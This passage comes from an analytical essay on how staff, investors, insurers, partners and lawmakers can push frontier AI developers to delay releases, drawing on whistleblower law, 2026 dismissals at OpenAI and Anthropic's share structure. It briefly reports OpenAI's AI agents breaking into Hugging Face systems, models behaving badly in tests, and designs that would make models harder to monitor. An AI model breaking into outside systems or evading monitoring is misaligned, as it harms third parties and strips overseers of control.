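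The signatories had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale, which went ahead after he returned, in doubt. Many employees also admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and the directors had given almost no explanation for dismissing him. Outsiders can't separate these motives, because loyalty, job security and share value all favoured the same demand.

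Those motives would conflict if employees demanded that the company hold back a lucrative model. An employee with $5 million in shares (another invented figure) might think a launch should wait. If the delay lowered the company's value by 2%, she would lose $100,000, and every colleague whose signature she needs would face a similar loss.

At Google, a protest by about 5% of the staff succeeded because the company could meet their demand while giving up very little. At OpenAI, almost all the staff joined the revolt, but their demand suited the executives and most of the investors. Neither case shows that employees can make a company's leaders give up a launch they badly want. The OpenAI revolt also removed a possible check on releases, because a board with the power to dismiss the chief executive could also have made him delay a launch.

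### Non-disparagement and the right to warn

Equity can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign and said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Within a week of the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI gave up little by changing the exit papers, as was the case with the concessions that companies have made to reporters.

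On 4 June, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had ties to Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 withheld their names. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

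Employees asked companies for four commitments. The first three were to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. The fourth, and most ambitious, was not to punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The risk must be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must run an internal channel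 for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and discovers a danger may not be protected. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to act, not reports to journalists or outside researchers.

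European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, and it can protect employees who disclose a breach publicly if earlier reports brought no action or the danger is imminent. But the employee has to be reporting a breach, so someone who reports a frightening but lawful release may not be protected. In the United States, employees of listed companies have some additional protection when they report suspected securities fraud. That could help someone at Anthropic, which is now listed, but only if the company had misled its shareholders about its safeguards.

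### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on monitoring its models. Today's reasoning models write out their working in text people can read, and all three had warned of new designs that would make models more capable but harder to monitor. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team had them unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. A week later the company dismissed all three in separate meetings.

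OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It wrote that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their open letter described (the full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Korbak gave a different account, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

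Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Astral Codex Ten calls the leak accusations apparently false, but that judgement rests largely on the researchers' account. The effect on colleagues depends more on what they believe happened than on what did. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the three as saying that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which of the researchers' actions it considered violations, so employees who now want to consult an outside evaluator have to guess what is allowed.

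OpenAI had set a precedent in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, one of them from the team that Leike co-led, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. California's newer law might help Korbak and his colleagues if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for warnings they gave inside the company. It would do little for them if the reason was their contact with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

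### A letter that companies could endorse

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published a statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The full request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is that the US government "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone.

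Some coverage overstated what the employees asked for. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked for the means to slow it later if that became necessary. In their statement, they did not mention a particular model or ask an employer to postpone anything.

That wording helps explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it. Agreeing to it cost them no revenue, and any resulting slowdown would bind their competitors too. Many of the signatories also ran the companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so this was not really a case of staff confronting management. People could also sign without agreeing on much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination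 to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

The number of signatories grew to 1,386 by October. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an outside count, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, which found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, had signed by the first evening. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* includes Jasmine Wang's later guess that 8–10% of all frontier laboratory staff had signed. Her figure looks high, because even if all 1,386 signatories came from those three companies, they would make up about 5% of the 26,259 employees in the LinkedIn count.

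That is close to the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter, but those employees had told their own employer to drop a named contract. No comparable change in a release followed *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving capabilities could be necessary.

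Giving up his Anthropic equity made him more credible. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He was warning about what competition would lead companies to do, so he identified no specific fault that Anthropic could have corrected by postponing a model.

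Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling systems far more capable than people, but he stayed in his job. The two men held almost the same view of the danger, yet Coxon chose what Hirschman calls exit and Hubinger chose voice, which suggests that they disagreed about whether staying could do any good.

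Within days Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to resignations and employees' warnings, but also to the summer's security breaches. OpenAI had already paused some training runs by then, and Coxon's post can't have caused those pauses. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of its own researchers' concerns. But those concerns were about how the model behaved in tests, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic didn't affect the test results.

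### The report of 24 November

The most direct staff objection to releasing models was anonymous. *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most capable unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for their own internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

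Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but not all of them worked at the companies, and people who talk to reporters about danger are more likely to be worried than their colleagues. "Many employees" could therefore mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The story is good evidence that employees seriously disagree, but it doesn't reliably show which side is larger.

In response, OpenAI said it had already adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced that it would hold back a particular model. IBTimes UK reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price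 in early trading that day, though the report does not link the fall to the story.

### What weakens employees' leverage

The employees most likely to resign over a dangerous model are often those whose departure would delay it least. The launch slips if the engineers who train the model leave, but losing its safety testers may let the company launch sooner, since fewer people remain to object. OpenAI was ready to dismiss three prominent safety researchers at once, which suggests that it did not consider them irreplaceable, even if their skills were rare.

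Employees would have more leverage if they organised, because a company can replace one person more easily than fifty. An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that AI researchers hardly need a recognised union, because American law already protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions. A strike over catastrophic risk alone might not count as one over working conditions, and the company could then lawfully fire the strikers. The essay argues that firing dozens of scarce researchers would hurt the company more than the researchers. It also suggests that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could agree that neither group will build a hard-to-monitor design, which would answer the objection that a rival will build it anyway. The essay concedes that such a pact may be only borderline legal. Nobody has yet tested whether enough researchers would join.

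A stock market listing changes employees' financial reasons to stay or resign. Those who can sell their vested shares no longer have to stay until they find a private buyer, so some may feel freer to resign. But unvested shares now have a public price, and if it rises, employees give up more money by leaving. Those who stay can also see the same day how bad news affects their savings.

Recruitment also narrows the range of opinion. People who think nobody should build frontier models rarely apply to build them, and some who come to think so leave, as Coxon did. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories in July, so it evidently employs many worried people. But its employees mostly share the belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier, and anyone who believes that can answer every proposal to wait by arguing that a less careful rival will get there first.

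Automation could erode employees' remaining leverage. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems may start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If a developer can replace a departing researcher's work with more computing time, the threat to resign loses most of its force, even if the researcher's judgement of the model is just as good. If developers also automated the safety tests, fewer people would see the results and be able to warn others.

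## Investors, insurers and business partners

Frontier developers also depend on investors to pay for chips and salaries, on insurers, which may take on some of the liability if a model causes harm, and on larger technology companies that rent them computing power and resell their models. Any of these could make a launch harder by withdrawing support. But most of them also profit from the launch, so they have less reason than a worried researcher to want it postponed.

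How investors can press a developer depends on where it gets its money. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years, and Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI is still private. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it plans to wait until 2027 to go public, to see how the market receives Anthropic's shares.

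### Share prices and the cost of capital

Public anger can lower a company's share price if investors expect it to lead to lost sales, lawsuits or restrictive laws. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. After a 20% fall, for example, it must issue a quarter more shares. Leaders who expected a launch to cause such a fall would have a reason to postpone it, unless they expected the delay to worry investors even more.

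Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether protests lower share prices in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007). They collected *New York Times* reports of protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990 and measured each target's share price against the market, as King later did for boycotts. Protests lowered prices by roughly 0.4% to 1%. The fall was larger when a protest concerned workers or consumers and when it drew more coverage, and smaller when the media had already written a lot about the company.

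Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of November, so a fall of 1% would be a paper loss of $14 billion. A protest would probably have a smaller effect than in King and Soule's sample. Newspapers write about frontier developers almost every day, so investors already know that people fear AI.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic had priced the shares at $83, and they reached $115.10 that day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. This rise doesn't contradict King and Soule, because a rush to buy a newly listed share could easily hide a 1% fall from the protest.

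Journalists had disagreed beforehand about whether investors would punish Anthropic for caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against profit. In April, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding Claude Mythos from the public "could pay off in the long run".

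### The jump of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares closed at $106.45, up 15.86% from the previous Friday, adding about $190 billion to its value. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that some in the market thought the safety measures had made the company more trustworthy.

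That may be part of the explanation, but investors had other reasons to buy. The shares entered an MSCI index at the close that day, which forced funds that copy the index to buy them, as *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) explains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) adds speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) mentions new "buy" recommendations from several brokers, and bargain hunters who had bought after the price fell below $83 the week before.

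Large moves were also normal for these shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they had risen about 11% on the Friday, before Amodei announced the delay. On 3 December they were up another 9.3%, and CNA mentions no new delay that could explain it.

King and Soule's method would require an estimate of how far the shares would have risen without the announcement. Subtracting the Nasdaq index's 1.45% rise that day leaves about 14 percentage points, while subtracting Alphabet's 7.4% rise instead leaves about 8. Neither figure means much, because Anthropic had traded for only six days, far too few to show how its price normally moves with the market. King's boycott study also excluded cases in which other important company news came out in the same two days, and by that standard he would have had to exclude 30 November.

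Even if the announcement caused most of the rise, investors may not have been rewarding caution. *Anthropic-Aktie* raises the possibility that they expected regulators to treat a company with a reputation for safety more gently. Amodei also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. And a delay in training leaves existing products on the market, so any lost revenue was still months away.

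What happened that day is still some evidence that investors don't always punish a delay. If they had thought a six-week delay seriously harmful, the other news would have had to outweigh that harm by a wide margin. An executive who wants to postpone a model can now point to at least one delay that did shareholders no visible damage.

### Growth and reputation at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, when its investors were reportedly impatient. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) relays reports that some shareholders were disappointed and wanted the company to catch up with Anthropic, which had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

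OpenAI paused anyway, so pressure for growth doesn't rule out every delay. But the pause was short, and Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Impatient investors raise *m* in the decision rule. The disappointment 刘 describes was about revenue, not safety.

Investors apparently pushed the other way over a much smaller product. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" to early 2026 while it improved its system for estimating users' ages, which at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. It then postponed the feature again, saying other work mattered more to users. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after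 staff and investors raised concerns. Some investors reportedly asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little commercial gain.

That question roughly states the decision rule. The company would lose little by waiting, while a scandal involving children could have done it serious harm. Public concern made such a scandal more likely and more costly, so investors had a financial reason to object even if they had no view on erotica. Their influence on the decision is uncertain because the report relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time, including its video app Sora. The same investors might have argued differently about a frontier model that the company's growth depended on.

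### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting if they have held a modest number of shares for long enough. Public concern can change both who files proposals and how large funds vote, since a pension fund has to answer to its members. But most proposals are advisory, so a board that loses the vote can still refuse to act, although it may then face a campaign against its directors.

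Shareholder proposals about AI at the large technology companies have mostly asked for reports on matters such as training data, misinformation and human rights. A report could reveal a weak safety process and give regulators or journalists something to act on, but it wouldn't set a launch date. In 2019, Amazon's shareholders considered a more direct proposal, on whether the company should sell facial recognition to governments.

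In 2025 shareholders rejected every outside proposal at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One of the better-supported proposals, at Microsoft in December, received about a quarter of votes. It was for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Microsoft's largest shareholders, had announced it would vote in favour.

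Microsoft and Amazon give each ordinary share one vote, so outside shareholders could in principle win there. At Alphabet and Meta, they can't win against the founders, who hold shares with ten votes each. These shares give Larry Page and Sergey Brin together just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg about 61% at Meta. If two thirds of the remaining votes at Meta went to a proposal he opposed, it would get 26% of the total and look like a clear defeat.

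When a founder holds most of a company's votes, that majority distorts what shareholder votes show about investors' concern. In 2024, a shareholder proposal asking Meta for a report on AI-generated misinformation won about 17% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg's votes went against it, and the votes in favor were more than two fifths of those held by everyone else.

In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, announced that for most shareholder proposals in the 2026 season it would no longer review companies' reasons for leaving them off the ballot. Companies could therefore exclude a proposal with less risk of a public rebuke from the SEC, though its sponsors could still sue.

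### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gives outside shareholders even less say than Meta does. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October, divides its common stock into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
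| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share also decides shareholder proposals, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out. If every public shareholder voted to make Anthropic publish its safety tests before each launch and the founders opposed it, the proposal would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

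Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over a release than the shareholders do. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, themselves, but the directors they elect form a majority of the board and could presumably replace him if he insisted on a dangerous launch. The trustees could take public concern seriously without losing money, but the public doesn't choose them and can't remove them.

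It is also unclear whether the trust would win a dispute with the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The *Los Angeles Times* finds the likely outcome of such a dispute unclear.

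Anthropic can therefore postpone a model without fear that angry shareholders will replace its leaders. According to KSL, the design is meant to insulate the company from investors so that it can pursue what it thinks is best for humanity. But the founders could just as easily ignore investors who were frightened of a model.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but it outlined its control structure publicly when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and held about 26% of its shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release, a much more specific power than any Anthropic's trust has over a single model. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders'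 profits, in decisions on safety and security. Here too, investors can't force a launch the committee opposes, nor can the public make the committee act.

### What Anthropic told its investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to describe what could reduce their value. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of its prospectus, for this. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus counted harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. That narrow view is useful here because it shows which forms of public concern the company expects to cost it money.

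In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would discuss public hostility to AI. The company then warned that a serious accident with any developer's model could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic can't prevent a rival's accident by delaying its own launch, so Δ*p* is small for this risk.

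According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also expects trouble from changing attitudes to data centers, which could limit its access to electricity and water, and from disagreement over the political and social positions it takes or fails to take. These problems would raise its costs or lose it customers, but neither gives it a reason to hold back a specific model.

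Anthropic told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may judge wrongly. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company said it might discover a dangerous capability only after launch and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". It also said that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even at shareholders' expense, and that its safety measures could slow it relative to less careful competitors.

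These warnings slightly reduce the legal risk of delaying a launch, because a shareholder who sues over the delay will struggle to claim that investors weren't told it could happen. The directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit gives them a further defence.

Anthropic's prospectus shows financial reasons not to delay a release. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, and more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A delay wouldn't cost Anthropic all of that, since customers would keep using existing models, but older models evidently lose their appeal fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company had also committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing. Anthropic will owe much of that money even if a new model is delayed.

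Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He wrote that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company but considered its other proposals for pacing AI useful only if the whole industry joined in. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run. Mowshowitz may have read the company correctly and it may have changed its mind in response to later events, or a six-week delay may have seemed acceptable. Either way, investors who had bought shares on the strength of the prospectus had no promise that the company would keep pace with its rivals and no votes to demand one.

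### Insurance

An insurer could influence a release by refusing cover, charging more for it or insisting on certain tests first. Insurers respond to expected claims, so opinion polls matter to them only indirectly, for instance if hostile juries award larger damages or politicians make it easier to sue.

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such claims from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

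Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, such as a bank whose chatbot gives a customer false information. If the bank can't insure against the mistake, it may ask the developer to accept the liability or choose a more limited product. The developer would then find its product harder to sell, probably some time after launch.

Developers' insurance is small compared with the harm they describe. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

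In the earlier invented example, a four-week delay costs $800 million and the possible sanction is $10 billion. A developer with $300 million of cover would bear $9.7 billion of the sanction itself, and the delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of the sanction by about 8.2 percentage points. Without cover, a reduction of 8 points would be enough, so losing its insurance would hardly change the developer's decision.

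Insurers would have much more influence if the law required developers to carry substantial insurance, as it does for the operators of nuclear plants. A developer would then need an insurer's agreement before launch, and the insurer would have a financial reason to examine the model. Without such a law, a developer that can't find insurance can launch uninsured, and if an accident then costs more than the company is worth, the victims bear the remaining cost.

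### Partners under political pressure: Libra

Business partners once helped weaken a major technology launch after politicians threatened their other business. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency it planned to launch in 2020 with 27 other founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. Facebook was still recovering from the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data, and many people didn't want it to run a currency. Within hours of the announcement, Maxine Waters, who chaired the financial services committee of the House of Representatives, asked Facebook to stop work on Libra.

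PayPal left the Libra Association on 4 October. Four days later, Senators Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that if they joined Libra, they could expect close scrutiny of all their payment business, not only the part connected with the currency. All three companies withdrew on 11 October, along with eBay and Mercado Pago. Booking Holdings followed, and the 21 remaining members signed the association's charter on 14 October.

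The threat worked because the companies had far more to lose from a general investigation than they could earn from a small stake in an untested currency. Facebook had much stronger reasons to continue with Libra, so the senators targeted its partners instead. The partners could also leave easily, since Libra had no users and they hadn't yet signed the charter.

Their departure delayed the project and hurt Facebook's credibility but did not end it. Facebook and the remaining members redesigned Libra in April 2020. They added simpler coins, each tied to one national currency, and kept the planned multi-currency coin as a composite of these. They later renamed the project Diem. The association found a California bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar coin, but in January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate without having launched one. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that talks with federal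 regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead. David Marcus, who had led it at Facebook, claimed in 2024 that the regulators had no legal objection and had stopped Diem for political reasons by discouraging banks from taking part. Marcus had an obvious interest in blaming politics, but in both men's accounts the government's resistance was decisive.

### Could an AI developer's partners leave?

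A senator who wanted to repeat this with a frontier model would probably start with the cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to AI developers and resell their models to businesses, and all three have large government contracts that a hostile Congress could threaten. If one of them refused to offer a new model, the developer would lose some of the customers it had planned to reach.

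These companies are much more closely tied to AI than Visa was to Libra. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon about $110 billion and Google about $114.5 billion for computing, so either would risk losing that revenue by ending the relationship. If one reseller refused to offer a model, customers could still get it from another or directly from Anthropic. The strategic partners hold Class N shares, which carry no votes, so they can't press their objections at a shareholder meeting instead.

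Large customers might find it easier to leave. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can stop buying at any time. A bank or hospital that feared public criticism could refuse to use a new model until someone outside the company had tested it. If enough customers did this at the same time, the developer would gain less by launching early.

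The Pentagon, the most prominent customer to put pressure on Anthropic, wanted fewer restrictions. It asked to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when it filed its prospectus. In that filing, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

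## Legislators: statutes, hearings and the threat of law

The senators who frightened Visa and Mastercard into leaving Libra used only a letter. Legislators can also ban a release by law, which no reporter, employee or shareholder can do, and they can force a company to hand over documents. They depend on voters for their jobs, so public concern should reach them more easily than an insurer or a cloud company.

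### How far opinion moves policy

Researchers disagree about how much voters' opinions affect laws. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed studies of this effect and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases they had tested. In at least a third, the effect was large enough to matter in practice. The effect was larger on issues people cared about, and lobbying didn't cancel it out. However, pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, so these results may not hold for obscure ones.

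Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. People at the 90th percentile of income and organised interest groups each had substantial independent influence, while people on middle incomes had almost none once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

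Omar Bashir (2015) objected that rich and middle-income Americans agree so often that this method can't reliably separate their influence, and could show no middle-income influence even if there were some. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

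In September 2025, 80% of American adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Gallup asked about a general principle rather than a specific bill, and at Gilens and Page's rate, even that much support would produce a given law less than half the time. Their critics would expect middle-income voters to get the policies they want about as often as rich voters do, but none of these researchers found that a large majority is enough by itself to pass a law.

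Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how several rich democracies regulated corporate takeovers and executive pay, using press coverage to measure public attention. Few voters followed takeover rules, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and had little to gain by opposing them. Executive pay made headlines, and managers had much less control over the result. If AI follows the same pattern, companies should get their way least often on questions that voters can easily follow, such as whether a data center is built nearby. They should get their way most often on the details of a frontier AI law, such as the size of a fine, which someone who just thinks AI is moving too fast will probably never hear about.

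### Concessions to head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), explains why companies make concessions before a law requires them. In its model, people who want less pollution must spend money on organising and lobbying to get a law. Companies can therefore head off the law by voluntarily cutting pollution just enough that lobbying is no longer worth the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to campaigners and would cost them $60 million to win. If the companies voluntarily provide slightly more than $40 million of that benefit, the law would add less than $60 million, and the campaigners will give up.

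Maxwell and his colleagues tested the model on toxic chemical releases in American states between 1988 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell faster where more people belonged to such groups. The correlation doesn't prove that companies were trying to avoid a law, since states with many conservationists may also have had stricter officials, but better evidence of such a motive is hard to get.

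The model predicts that companies will concede as little as they can. For a frontier developer, that probably means publishing a safety framework or inviting an outside evaluator, which costs far less than postponing a launch. The large developers did publish frameworks before any American law required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, but said that not all developers reported consistently enough, and made frameworks compulsory. The voluntary frameworks didn't prevent a law, but they probably influenced its content, because the companies were already doing much of what SB 53 requires.

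### California

California's legislature had earlier tried to restrict releases directly. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

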